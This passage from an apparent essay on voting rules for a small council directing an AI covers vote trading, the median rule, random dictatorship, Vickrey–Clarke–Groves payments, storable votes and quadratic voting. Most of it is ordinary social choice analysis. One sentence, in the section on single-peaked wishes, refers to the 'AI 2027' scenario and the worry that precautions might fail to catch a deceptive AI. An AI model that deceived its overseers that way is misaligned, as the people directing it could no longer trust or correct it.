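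The students knew each other's preferences exactly, whereas the members in Jones (2024), *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, know only how preferences are spread across the group. In the main model, two members of a committee, typically of eleven, can swap votes on two questions. Either may give up a vote that would have been decisive, or gain a vote that the other would have cast the same way anyway. Jones finds that these trades usually reduce the group's total welfare, though some patterns of preference make them very valuable. A likely reason is that, on each question traded, one member's opinion counts twice and the other's is not counted.

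Jones also points out that members have an incentive to lie about what they want to make themselves more attractive trading partners. Suppose Y is actually worth +1 to Ada, so that it would pass with her vote and Ben's. If she pretends to oppose it, she can demand his vote for X in return for a vote she would have cast anyway. Both orders then pass, which raises Ada's gain from 1 point to 6 and lowers Ben's from 5 to 4. The trick would fail if the AI told Ben what Ada really wanted.

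### Selling votes

Members might also buy votes with money. Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2010), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, model a market for votes on a single yes-or-no question and prove that the equilibrium they construct always makes one member a dictator. Part of the reason is that once somebody holds three votes out of five, the other two are worthless, so a buyer has reason to seek either a majority or no extra votes.

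Vote selling can harm the council even when the buyer is the member who cares most. Suppose an order would benefit Ada by 5 points and harm each of the other four members by 2. She could buy Ben's and Chen's votes for the equivalent of 2.2 points each. All three would gain slightly, but Dana and Eli would lose 2 each, and the council's total would fall by 3.

Payments can also prevent harmful trades if outsiders can join the bargaining. In the first example, Chen loses 10 points from the trade if he loses 5 from each order. He could pay Ada and Ben 4.5 each to call it off, and all three would be better off than with the trade. If he loses only 3 from each order, his total loss of 6 is less than their combined gain of 8, so he won't pay enough to stop them and the beneficial trade goes ahead. *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (2023) studies enforceable promises of this general kind, made before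 a vote by groups ranging from two members to the whole committee. But Ada and Ben could threaten harmful trades just to get Chen to pay them to stop.

### Evidence from real legislatures

Vote trading is hard to measure in practice because both sides usually want to keep a deal secret, as *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (2016) explains. A vote against a legislator's apparent interests could be half of a trade, or it could reflect persuasion, party discipline or a change of mind. The study looks for patterns of legislators supporting each other's bills.

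The evidence Casella and Palfrey review is mostly from the US Congress. Thomas Stratmann, for example, identified votes that went against the interests of a legislator's constituents and attributed a substantial fraction of them to trading. *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* also cites evidence of trades between members of parliament. There is much less evidence on bodies the size of our council. Casella and Palfrey think trading is common on school boards, faculty committees and the boards of building owners' associations, but they base this on everyday experience and note that such groups rarely produce analysable data. We can therefore reasonably expect members of a council of three to twenty to trade votes, but we can't say how often they would or how much harm it would do.

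### If the AI enforces the trades

Casella and Palfrey let members trade ballots permanently, but real members can usually only promise their votes. Suppose the council votes on X first and Ben keeps his word. When the vote on Y comes, Ada gets 5 points if she breaks her promise and 4 if she keeps it. Ben can foresee this, so he may refuse to trade unless he trusts her or expects to need her cooperation later.

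The council's AI could remove this problem by recording the deal and counting each vote only if the other member also complies. It could also find far more trades than people would. Ten yes-or-no orders have 1,024 possible results, and a computer that knew the members' wishes could check almost instantly which groups would gain from each. This would help members find deals that benefit everyone, such as the five-order package that no pair could arrange. But it would also make trading systematic, the condition under which Riker and Brams expected their paradox to occur.

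The outcome also depends on when the AI makes a deal binding. If it binds Ada and Ben immediately, it is too late for Chen to make a counteroffer. If members can change partners until the vote, Chen can offer to vote for X if Ada votes against Y. Ada would get 5 points instead of 4, and Chen would lose 3 instead of 6. But Ben could then propose to Chen that they reject both orders, which would return the council to where it started. Open bargaining lets outsiders defend themselves, but when there is a cycle, members may not settle on anything before the deadline.

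Long-term deals are more dangerous. Buchanan and Tullock thought that 51 farmers could not exploit the other 49 for long, because the minority could tempt two of them away with a better offer. An AI that enforced a permanent pact would remove that protection. If Ada and Ben told it to cast their votes together for twenty years, Chen would have no influence for those twenty years, however generous his offer. A council that wanted the benefits of trading could let the AI enforce only deals about votes at the same meeting, and require it to show each deal to all members beforehand.

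### If ballots are secret

A secret ballot could discourage trading by making promises hard to check. Buchanan and Tullock give this as one reason why trading is unlikely in referendums. Secrecy works less well in a small group. In a council of three, if Ben votes for Y and it still fails, he knows that Ada broke her promise to support it. In a council of fifteen, he often couldn't tell who had broken a promise.

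Secrecy also works only if members can't prove how they voted. If Ada can have the AI confirm her vote to Ben, he can check whether she kept her side of a trade. The council would have to forbid the AI from confirming votes and from enforcing trades itself, since an AI that counted the votes would have access to all of them.

Members can also do without promises by combining their orders. If Ada proposes "X and Y" as a single order, she and Ben both prefer it to nothing, so it passes 2–1 even if nobody learns who voted for it. The council could prevent this by letting any member demand separate votes on the parts. But the same rule would let a member split the power station from the data centre, and the council might then reject both even though most members wanted them together.

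## Rules that resist misreporting when wishes have a known shape

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply if a council never has to choose among more than two orders, or if its members' wishes follow certain patterns.

Simple majority voting is strategy-proof when there are only two orders, so a council might try to turn every question into a yes-or-no vote.

Suppose the AI currently spends none of its capacity on defence. Ada would like it to spend 10 per cent, Ben 30 and Chen 70, and each prefers whichever figure is closer to their ideal. If someone proposes 55 per cent, Ben votes yes because 55 is closer to 30 than 0 is. Chen also votes yes, and the proposal passes 2–1. Everyone has voted honestly, and nobody could have gained by lying. But Ben and Chen would also have passed a proposal of 30, or any other figure up to just under 60. Yes-or-no voting removes the members' reasons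 to lie by letting whoever makes the proposal choose the figure, much as a fixed agenda gives the choice to the chair.

### The median rule

The council could instead ask each member for a number and have the AI carry out the middle one. This is the *median rule*, and here it gives 30 per cent.

The rule is strategy-proof if members' wishes are *single-peaked*. The options must lie on a line, and each member must have one ideal point and like options less the further they lie from it in either direction. A member can rank two options on opposite sides of the ideal in either order, so Ben could prefer 70 to 10 or 10 to 70. With three options on a line, four of the six possible rankings are single-peaked, and the other two put the middle option last.

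Chen's ideal of 70 is above the median of 30. The median stays at 30 if he reports 30 or any higher number, even 100, and falls further from 70 if he reports a lower one. The same reasoning applies to Ada, whose ideal is below the median, and Ben already has his ideal. The argument holds for any odd number of members and any numbers the others might report. Chen therefore gains nothing from reading his colleagues' logs or asking an adviser to predict their votes.

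Averaging the three numbers doesn't have this property. If everyone is honest, the average is 36.7 per cent. If Chen says 100 instead of 70, it rises to 46.7, which he prefers. Ada and Ben would respond by reporting 0, and the average would settle at 33.3 per cent, with all three reports false. Exaggeration matters more in a small council, since a 30-point lie moves the average by 10 points among three members but only 1.5 among twenty.

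People don't always notice that the median rule makes honesty safe. Jachimowicz (2025), in *Essays on Deliberation and Voting in Small-Groups*, cites an experiment by Puppe and Rollmann in which participants rarely voted sincerely under the median rule, though their votes were more extreme under averaging. In Jachimowicz's own experiment, where participants had to pay a small cost to vote, those with extreme ideals voted less often than theory predicted. This could matter to a council because if Chen didn't vote, only Ada's 10 and Ben's 30 would remain, with no single middle vote for the median rule to select. Advisers could help by explaining that honesty is safe and that every vote affects where the middle lies.

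### Black's theorem

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that single-peaked wishes also prevent preference cycles. With an odd number of members, the median choice beats every other option in a majority vote. Ada and Ben prefer 30 to any higher figure, and Ben and Chen prefer it to any lower one.

No cycle can occur when the orders lie on a line and every member has single-peaked wishes. If majorities preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, the majority preferring C to A and the majority preferring A to B would share at least one member, who would rank B last. By the same reasoning, someone would rank A last and someone would rank C last. But one of the three orders lies between the other two, and nobody with single-peaked wishes ranks the middle one last. Longer cycles are impossible too, because with an odd number of members, some three of the orders in any longer cycle would form a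 cycle themselves.

This gives a quick test for the council's original choice. Ada ranks Defence last, Ben ranks Medicine last and Chen ranks Energy last, so no line makes all three members' wishes single-peaked.

A series of majority votes reaches the same result as the median rule if everyone votes honestly, but it is easier to manipulate. Suppose the council votes between 10 and 30 per cent, then between the winner and 70, and that Ben would rather have 70 than 10. Chen can vote for 10 in the first round. It beats 30 with his vote and Ada's, then loses to 70, his ideal. Ada can prevent this only by looking ahead and voting for 30. Chen's votes imply the ranking 70, 10, 30, which isn't single-peaked. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, note that the opportunities for manipulation in a more recent challenge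 to the classic result also involve departures from single-peaked preferences. The median rule avoids the problem because each member reports one number and cannot submit such a ranking.

### Moulin's fixed votes

The ordinary median lets a bare majority decide, but a council may want to make the status quo harder to change. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin identified every rule that is strategy-proof for single-peaked wishes, treats all members alike, and never picks a result when there is another that every member prefers. As *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) states the theorem, each such rule adds *n* − 1 fixed votes to the *n* members' votes and takes the median of all the votes. A council of three therefore chooses two fixed votes when it writes its constitution.

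| Fixed votes | All five votes | Result | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100 | 0, 10, 30, 70, 100 | 30 | Picks the ordinary median |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 10, 30, 70 | 10 | Picks the lowest figure any member names |
| 20 and 20 | 10, 20, 20, 30, 70 | 20 | Stays at 20 unless all three want to move the same way |

Fixed votes can also raise the voting threshold for change. In a council of ten, three fixed votes at 0, three at 20 and three at 100 keep spending at its current 20 per cent unless at least seven members want to move it in the same direction. No member has a reason to lie under this rule.

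*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) gives another version of the theorem, which drops the condition that rules out results everyone would swap for another and allows *n* + 1 fixed votes. If a council of three set all four of its fixed votes at 40 or below, the AI could never spend more than 40 per cent on defence, even if every member wanted 60. A council's founders might want such a cap on a dangerous activity.

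### Orders with several numbers

Many orders involve more than one number. In the earlier example about research speed and sharing, Ada's ideal was (0, 0), Ben's (10, 0) and Chen's (0, 10). Black's theorem doesn't extend to such orders. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) points out that cycles remain possible when preferences are single-peaked in several dimensions.

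Strategy-proof rules still exist. The council can take the median of each number separately, which gives (0, 0). Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti proved in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees* that any strategy-proof rule that can reach every possible result is a generalised version of this one. So a council that wants honest reports on such questions has few other rules to choose from.

The result can still be bad for everybody. Suppose the council adds a third number, for safety testing, and the members' ideals are (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). The separate medians give (0, 0, 0), which is 10 away from each ideal. All three members would prefer (3, 3, 3), which is 8.2 away from each.

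Separate medians may also give a combination that the AI can't carry out, for example when the members are dividing all of its capacity among the three projects.

| Member | Medicine | Energy | Defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Ben | 20% | 50% | 30% | 100% |
| Chen | 30% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 30% | 90% |

The medians leave 10 per cent of the capacity unused. The AI could scale them up so that each project gets a third, but that would bring back the incentive to lie. If Ada reports 60, 20 and 20, the median for Energy falls to 20 and Medicine's scaled share rises to 37.5 per cent. She gains if she cares much more about Medicine than about the other two. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa show in *Strategy-Proof Voting on Compact Ranges* (1998) that when some combinations are unavailable, only generalised medians that meet an extra condition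 remain strategy-proof.

### Voting by committees

Some questions have no natural scale. For example, a council may want to choose which orders to give from a list, with any combination allowed. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991) studied this problem for members with separable preferences in *Voting by Committees*.

Under *voting by committees*, each order has its own fixed list of winning coalitions, which are groups of members whose support is enough to pass it. Adding a supporter to a winning coalition must never make it lose. Each member says which orders they want, and an order passes if its supporters include a winning coalition. A council of five might adopt these rules:

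| Order | Support needed |
|---|---|
| Publish the AI's medical findings | Any three members |
| Build a data centre | Dana, who manages the budget, and any two others |
| Change the AI's goals | All five members |

If Ada, Ben and Chen want all three orders while Dana and Eli want none, the AI publishes the findings and does nothing else.

Barberà and colleagues proved that when preferences are separable, a rule that can produce every combination of orders is strategy-proof exactly when it is voting by committees. Under these rules, Ada's support can only help an order pass, and if she wants an order, she wants it whatever else the council decides. She therefore does best by supporting exactly the orders she likes. It is harder to prove that no other rule that can produce every combination is strategy-proof. For example, a rule that made the threshold for the data centre depend on the vote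 about medical findings would give some member a reason to lie in at least one profile.

A council can therefore set a low threshold for routine orders and a high one for irreversible orders without rewarding dishonesty. But as Stanford's chapter notes, the members may all prefer another outcome to the one they get. In an earlier example with five members and five orders, majority voting rejects every order, although passing all five would benefit everyone. With three or more orders, only dictatorial versions of voting by committees always avoid such results.

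#### When orders interact

Voting by committees stops being strategy-proof if members' views of one order depend on whether another passes. Suppose the council votes separately, by majority, on building a power station and a data centre. Ada gains 5 points if both pass and loses 1 if only one does. Ben wants only the data centre, and Chen wants neither. If Ada votes for both, only the data centre passes, so she does better by voting against both.

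If Ada honestly supports both, the power station fails 2–1 and the data centre passes 2–1, so she loses a point and would do better to vote against the data centre. But if Ben had wanted both, the same lie would have lost her 6 points, because only the power station would have passed. Her best vote now depends on what she thinks Ben will do, which a strategy-proof rule is supposed to prevent.

Stanford's chapter gives a similar example from AI training. Developers might want to ask people about helpfulness and harmlessness separately, but a very helpful answer may unavoidably carry some risk of harm, so the two judgements depend on each other.

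The council could combine the power station and data centre into one decision with four possible results: neither, only the power station, only the data centre, or both. If members might rank those four in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again. Choosing among Medicine, Energy and Defence is an extreme case of interaction, since giving one order rules out the other two. Voting by committees is more promising for orders that use different resources and affect different things, but such orders may be uncommon.

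### Lying together

So far, we have considered only one member misreporting at a time. A rule is *group strategy-proof* if no group of members can all gain by misreporting together. *Individual versus group strategy-proofness* examines conditions under which every strategy-proof rule is also group strategy-proof.

Majority voting between two orders resists misreporting, even by groups. If every member of a group would gain from reversing the result, they all prefer the losing order, so the honest members have already voted for it.

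The median rule also resists misreporting by groups. In the defence example, any rise above 30 hurts Ben and Ada, so a group can gain from one only if every member has an ideal above 30. Their honest votes are already above the median, so changing them cannot raise it. The same reasoning applies to a fall, and to median rules that include fixed votes.

This protection disappears when the council takes separate medians of several numbers. In the example about speed and sharing, neither Ben nor Chen can improve on (0, 0) by acting alone. But if both report (4, 4), the median of each number becomes 4, which brings the outcome closer to both of their ideals. Voting by committees has the same weakness, because members can trade votes on different orders.

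A council that used the median rule would settle many numbers over a year. Its members couldn't gain from a joint lie about one number considered alone, but Ben might still report a higher figure for defence if Chen did him a favour on another question. Group strategy-proofness on each question therefore doesn't prevent members from trading false reports across questions.

### Would a council's wishes have these shapes?

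Single-peaked wishes seem most likely when a question is about an amount, such as how much to spend or how long to delay. Even then, a member may think a half-measure is the worst choice. The committee's three options for Agent-4 in *AI 2027* run from cautious to fast, but a member who thought the middle option's extra precautions would cause delay without catching a deceptive AI might reasonably rank that option last.

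Even one member whose wishes are not single-peaked can have a reason to lie under the median rule. Suppose Chen thinks defence is worth doing properly or hardly at all, so he ranks 70 per cent first, 10 second and 30 last. If he honestly reports 70, the median is 30, his worst result. If he reports 10, the median drops to 10, his second choice. His lie gives Ada and Ben no reason to lie, because honesty is still the best choice for any member whose own wishes are single-peaked, whatever the others want.

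Single-peaked wishes are unlikely to arise by chance in a larger council. If three members ranked three orders at random, the chance that a single line fitted all their rankings would be 78 per cent. With twenty members it would be less than 0.1 per cent, so a council of that size would need some common way of looking at the question for its wishes to be single-peaked.

The wishes of selfish members dividing data centres also do not fit on a line. Each member cares about their own share, so no single scale captures what they all want. These rules are therefore of little help in some of the council's sharpest conflicts.

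A council would be safer deciding which kinds of question use the median rule before members submit their rankings, rather than asking the AI to check whether the rankings are single-peaked and then choosing a rule. Elkind and colleagues describe a fast algorithm for this check, but members could manipulate the result. If the council used the median rule for single-peaked rankings and the Borda count otherwise, a member who preferred the Borda result could submit a ranking that stopped the set from being single-peaked.

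### Does discussion make wishes single-peaked?

Discussion might lead members to see a question along the same line. Riker, who thought cycles were almost universal, accepted that a shared view of the political dimension would prevent them, but he expected such a view only on "issues of minor importance".

List and colleagues describe how this could happen. People discussing energy might first agree that the main question is how much to pay for cleaner power, then learn that coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Each person could then pick an ideal point on that scale and rank the other sources by their distance from it. They would still disagree about which source was best, but they would agree that the choice was a trade-off between cost and cleanliness.

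List and colleagues tested this with nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. Participants ranked three to five options before and after the weekend, on thirteen issues across the nine polls. For each issue, the researchers found the line that fitted the most people and calculated the share whose rankings were single-peaked along it. That share rose by an average of 10.1 percentage points.

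| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 48.6% | 62.7% |
| Moderate | 3 | 30.8% | 42.4% |
| High | 3 | 75.1% | 74.5% |

The largest rise, from 51.5 to 80.3 per cent, was on whether towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue. The options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. Agreement on a favourite option rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average, so people had not simply come round to the same view.

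The high-attention issues, which included the future of the British monarchy, are probably the best guide to a council's major decisions, and they showed no overall gain. People may already have made the easy progress by discussing them before the weekend. On these three issues, though, the share rose by 8.1 points among participants who finished the weekend knowing more and fell by 10.6 points among the rest. That is somewhat encouraging for a council with excellent advisers, but the participants were members of the public with no power over the result, whereas council members might each have a great deal to gain.

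Self-interest and stubbornness could make discussion less useful. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated groups whose members revise their preferences after hearing each other's. When members were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create inconsistent group preferences rather than remove them. In experiments by Jachimowicz, groups of five discussed how many points to keep for themselves. In mixed groups, selfish participants tended to hold their positions while generous ones moved towards the group's median. The experiments included only a small number of groups. If council members behaved the same way, though, discussion would shift the median towards whoever was least willing to compromise, and the median rule would select that shifted position.

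## Rules that use chance, payments or vote budgets

The median rule and voting by committees work only if members' preferences follow a particular pattern. A council whose members might rank the orders in any way can still draw lots, charge members for changing the result, or give them a limited stock of votes to spread over many decisions.

### Drawing a member by lot

Under *random dictatorship*, the AI picks a member at random and carries out the order that member ranks first. Ada's report matters only if the AI draws her name, and then she gets whatever she ranked first. So she can never do better than to name her true favourite, however well her adviser predicts the others' reports. The rule also gives minorities some power. If Ada and Ben agreed on everything, they would always outvote Chen under majority rule, but under random dictatorship the AI would draw his name a third of the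 time.

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) works out which rules that turn members' rankings into a probability for each order the council could give are strategy-proof. Under a strategy-proof rule, no member can raise the average value of the result to them by misreporting their ranking.

Every strategy-proof rule of this kind amounts to picking at random from a list of simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one member's ranking or allows only two orders to ever win. If the menu has at least three orders, and the rule never picks an order when every member prefers the same alternative to it, the rule must choose a dictator at random.

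One of Gibbard's example rules draws two orders at random and holds a majority vote between them. Nobody gains by lying, because a false vote can only help the order that the member likes less. But with a menu of Medicine, Energy, Defence and Housing, only three of the six possible pairs include Housing. So even if all three members rank Housing first, half the time the AI would carry out an order they all like less.

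Random dictatorship would pick Housing in that case, but it never picks a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Suppose Ada values Medicine at 10, Ben values Energy at 10 and Chen values Defence at 10. Each values Housing at 9 and the other two members' favourites at 0. Random dictatorship gives each member a one-in-three chance of getting their favourite, an average value of 3.3, while Housing would give each of them 9.

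The three could agree to name Housing, but each would gain by breaking the agreement. If Ben and Chen kept to it and Ada named Medicine, she would get 10 a third of the time and 9 otherwise, or 9.3 on average. The agreement would hold if the AI enforced it, as it might enforce a vote trade.

No strategy-proof rule avoids this drawback. Gibbard showed that the only strategy-proof rule that never chooses a lottery when all members would prefer another is a fixed dictatorship. This is partly because rankings don't show whether each member values Housing at 9, or at only 1 and would therefore prefer the draw. Asking members how strongly they feel doesn't help, because they can exaggerate. The economist Aanund Hylland showed that even when members report strengths of preference, any strategy-proof rule that respects unanimous wishes is a random dictatorship.

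Using chance only occasionally doesn't help either. Suppose the council votes by plurality and draws lots only to break ties. With their usual rankings, Ada, Ben and Chen each vote for a different order, so each order has a one-in-three chance. If Ben instead votes for Defence, his second choice, it wins outright. He gains if he values Defence at more than the average of his first and last choices. Barberà (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved more generally that if a rule uses chance only occasionally and respects unanimous wishes, it is either dictatorial or open to misreporting.

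#### Lotteries over irreversible orders

Gibbard called mixtures of these simple rules "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide. That seems too harsh for small decisions that can be reversed. If the council drew a name every week, each of three members would choose the AI's task about 17 times a year, and bad luck would mostly even out.

The luck of the draw does not even out when one draw can settle something for good. Suppose one member of a council of twenty wants an order that the other nineteen consider catastrophic. The order would never pass under majority rule. If a member drawn at random each week decides instead, it has a 5 per cent chance of passing each week and a 93 per cent chance of passing within a year.

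The council could write a list of forbidden orders into its constitution. The draw would stay strategy-proof, because no member's report could change the list. Letting members veto the chosen order would protect better against unforeseen dangers, but it would bring back strategic reports. Whoever won the draw would name the best order they expected the others to accept. A lottery over irreversible orders therefore seems acceptable only if every member could accept every possible result, as when the council must give the last data-centre site to one of several members.

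### Paying to change the result

Payments can make exaggeration expensive. Under the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule*, each member states how much each proposed order is worth to them in a common currency. The AI carries out the order with the highest total stated value. Any member whose report changed the result then pays an amount equal to the value the others lost because of the change.

| Member | Value of Medicine over Energy | Value of Energy over Medicine | Payment |
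|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 6 | | 5 |
| Ben | | 4 | 0 |
| Chen | | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Medicine wins by 6 to 5. Without Ada, Energy would have won, and Ben and Chen together would have been better off by 5, so she pays 5. Neither Ben nor Chen changed the result, so they pay nothing.

Ada's report affects whether she wins but not the price she pays. If she exaggerates, she still gets Medicine and pays 5. If she reports less than 5, she saves the payment but loses something worth 6 to her. Ben could make Energy win by reporting more than 5, but he would then pay 5 for a result worth only 4 to him. Whatever the others report, a member acting alone does best by reporting honestly.

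*A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976) shows that the rule also works when majority preferences form a cycle. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because the rule uses more information than rankings contain. The table below applies the rule to Ada, Ben and Chen's strengths of preference from the earlier example, multiplied by ten and treated as money.

| Member | Medicine | Energy | Defence | Best total for the others | Others' total from Energy | Payment |
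|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 9 | 0 | 15 (Defence) | 10 | 5 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 5 | 16 (Medicine) | 9 | 7 |
| Chen | 6 | 0 | 10 | 19 (Energy) | 19 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 19 | 15 | | | 12 |

Energy wins, but Ada and Ben pay 12 between them. If nobody receives that money, the council loses more than it gains from the rule, because Energy's total is only 4 higher than that of Defence, the worst order. Tideman and Tullock point out that payments are large here because there are so few voters. They estimate that if all Americans voted this way on the annual federal budget, the payments would total about $2,000.

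#### Where the payments go

The council can't simply share the payments among its members, because a member could then gain by exaggerating. In the first example, suppose it splits Ada's 5 equally among the three members, so Ben gets 1.67. If he reports 4.9 instead of 4, Medicine still wins, but Ada pays 5.9 and Ben's share rises to 1.97. Tideman and Tullock conclude that the council must waste the money or give it to people who don't vote. They also suggest that two communities could exchange the money they collect.

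Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, describe later attempts to solve this problem. Martin Bailey proposed basing each member's refund on what the others would have paid if that member had been absent, so that members can't increase their own refunds by lying. In the first example, though, this would return only 1.25 of the 5 that Ada pays. Mark Walker proved in 1980 that no rule can both make honesty always the best choice and guarantee that payments and refunds balance. Other economists balanced the budget by charging members the *expected* cost of their reports, but this requires the members and whoever sets the charges to have the same beliefs about how everyone will vote.

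Tideman tried the payments in a college fraternity. The payments changed about 10 per cent of decisions compared with ordinary voting, according to *Clarke-Groves-Tideman-Tullock "perfect" scheme for voting-with-money*. Members' reported benefits rose by about 2.25 per cent, but the payments came to 3.04 per cent. In a council of similar size or smaller, the payments would probably also exceed the added benefits, which would be a problem unless the money went somewhere useful, such as to the public.

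#### What members could pay with

Money might mean little to council members if their AI could make almost anything they wanted to buy. They would need to pay with something that stayed scarce, such as land, computing time or influence over later decisions. If Ada pays with computing time, the AI could use that time to help people outside the council.

The rule finds the order with the highest total value only if one unit of payment matters about equally to everyone. If Ada owns most of the council's chips, she can offer a lot of computing time for an order she barely wants. Payment also makes a member poorer, which can change what they would pay next. Tideman and Tullock give an example with two voters who report separately what they would pay for each comparison. A beats B by 32 to 31, B beats C by 22 to 21, and C beats A by 51 to 50. They avoid the cycle by making each voter use a single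 scale, which loses some accuracy.

The rule also lets members confiscate another member's property if they value it more than the owner does. Tideman and Tullock would rely on constitutional limits to prevent this.

#### Collusion

Suppose Ben values Energy over Medicine by 4 and Chen by 1, but both report 100. Energy wins by 200 to 6. It would still win by 100 to 6 if either were absent, so neither changes the result alone and neither pays. Ada loses something worth 6 to her, while Ben and Chen together gain 5.

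Ben also has no reason to break the agreement. If he went back to reporting 4, Energy would still win and he would still pay nothing, although Chen would pay 2. Vote traders often gain by breaking their promises, so this kind of collusion may be easier to sustain than vote trading. Auctions where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid follow the same principle and have a similar problem. In *Bidder collusion*, Marshall and Marx (2006) found that a cartel can eliminate competition among its members in these auctions even if it can't control their bids.

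In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom give an example with two broadcasting licences. One bidder would pay $2 billion for the pair, and two others would each pay $0.5 billion for a single licence. If the two smaller bidders each offer $2 billion, they win and pay nothing. Ausubel and Milgrom list this among the reasons sellers rarely use Vickrey auctions. Tideman and Tullock acknowledged that coalitions could exploit the payments but suspected that most voting methods were more vulnerable. That may be true in a large electorate, but two members of a small council can easily agree to lie together.

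### Storable votes

Members could give up some influence over later decisions to gain more over the current one. The economist Alessandra Casella's *storable votes* give each member a stock of votes to spread over a series of yes-or-no decisions. The side that casts more votes wins each decision, so a member who cares strongly about one order can save votes for it.

Bonus votes can help with deals that pairs of members can't arrange. In an earlier example, each of five members wanted a different order, which was worth 10 to them and cost every other member 1. Ordinary voting rejected all five orders 4–1. Suppose each member gets one regular vote on every order and five bonus votes. If they all put their bonus votes on their own orders, each order passes 6–4 and every member gains a net 6.

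The same votes can also leave every member worse off. In another earlier example, each project gives one member 8 points and takes 2 points from each of the five members. If members again put their bonus votes on their own projects, all five projects pass and each member loses 2 points overall. No member can do better by changing only her own votes. Storable votes let Ada show which order she cares about most, but not whether it helps her more than it harms the others.

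Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An experimental study of storable votes*, tested the system on 182 students at two Californian universities. Groups of two, three or six voted on two or three proposals in a row. Each student had one regular vote per proposal and as many bonus votes as there were proposals. A computer drew each student's value for each proposal from the whole numbers between −100 and 100, excluding 0, with equal probability. Students saw only their own value for the current proposal, and they earned its absolute value if the vote went their way. In most sessions they repeated this 30 times, with new groups each time.

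Almost all the students cast more votes when they had more at stake. Few followed the theory's exact strategy, but their total earnings were close to what it predicted. Casella and colleagues scored the results on a scale where 0 means tossing a coin whenever members disagree, and 100 means always choosing the side with more at stake. Compared with ordinary voting, storable votes raised the average score by 38 points in groups of two and 4 points in groups of six, but lowered it by 3 points in groups of three.

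The theory predicts a similar loss for a council of five. The table gives the predicted scores for three proposals, on the same scale.

| Members | Ordinary votes | Storable votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 52.6 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 80.7 |
| 4 | 73.2 | 84.6 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 85.7 |
| 6 | 80.8 | 86.1 |
| 7 | 88.6 | 86.3 |

Ordinary voting does badly in even-numbered groups because ties are common. In odd-numbered groups it already works well, and storable votes create a new problem because a member with votes left over at the end may outvote colleagues who care more about the last proposal. Casella and colleagues expect storable votes to do better in larger groups or over longer series, but they calculated results for only two and three proposals.

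Leftover votes are especially dangerous if the last order is irreversible. Suppose a council of five makes twelve decisions and each member starts with twelve bonus votes. Ada can save all of hers and add them to her regular vote, casting thirteen votes on the final order. To defeat her, the other four must have kept at least ten bonus votes between them. A council could avoid this risk by deciding irreversible orders under a separate rule.

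### Quadratic voting

Lalley and Weyl note in *Quadratic Voting* that experience and Vickrey's own warnings suggested his exact scheme was usually impractical. Their alternative lets members buy votes for a total price equal to the square of the number they buy. One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Each extra vote costs more than the last, so a member stops buying when the next one isn't worth its price. If all members think an extra vote has the same chance of changing the result, a member who cares twice as much as another buys twice as many votes.

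The council can share out this money without distorting members' incentives, because each member's refund depends only on what the others paid. It could also use points instead of money, as Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 1979 for decisions about amounts. With 100 points, a member could cast ten votes on one question or five votes on each of four questions. Under simpler point systems, members usually do best by putting all their points on one question.

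Quadratic voting works best in a large electorate, where each voter has a similar, tiny chance of changing the result. A council of five does not meet that condition. Suppose an order would benefit Ada by 6 and harm each of the other four members by 1. If they all bought votes in proportion to their stakes, the order would pass 6–4, which is the best result overall. But if Ada expected four votes against her, she would buy only slightly more than four. If the others expected to lose, they would buy none, and she would need hardly any. One of them could then defeat her by buying only a few. The number of votes members buy may therefore depend more on their guesses about each other than on how much they care about the order.

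This rule at least makes lying expensive. Ben and Chen paid nothing for reporting 100 under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, but casting 100 votes here would cost each of them 10,000. Members can still gain from smaller deals. Ada would pay 16 to cast four votes herself, but if Ben cast two of them for her, they would pay only 8 in total.

### Linking many decisions

Jackson and Sonnenschein's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005) shows that a council can give its members good reason to be almost completely honest if it makes enough similar decisions together and limits how often each member can make each kind of claim.

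In their example, two members vote on yes-or-no decisions. Each member is equally likely to be strongly for, weakly for, weakly against or strongly against each one. With a single decision, both would always claim to feel strongly. With 100 decisions, the rule requires each member to make each of the four claims exactly 25 times, and then treats the claims as true. A member could still swap a strong claim with a weak one, but she would be more likely to win the decision she cared less about and lose the one she cared more about.

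Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that as the number of decisions grows, the share on which the quotas force members to lie shrinks towards zero. Each member can also get close to the intended average benefit by being as honest as the quotas allow, whatever the others do. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a detail in the definition of approximate honesty but confirmed the theorem.

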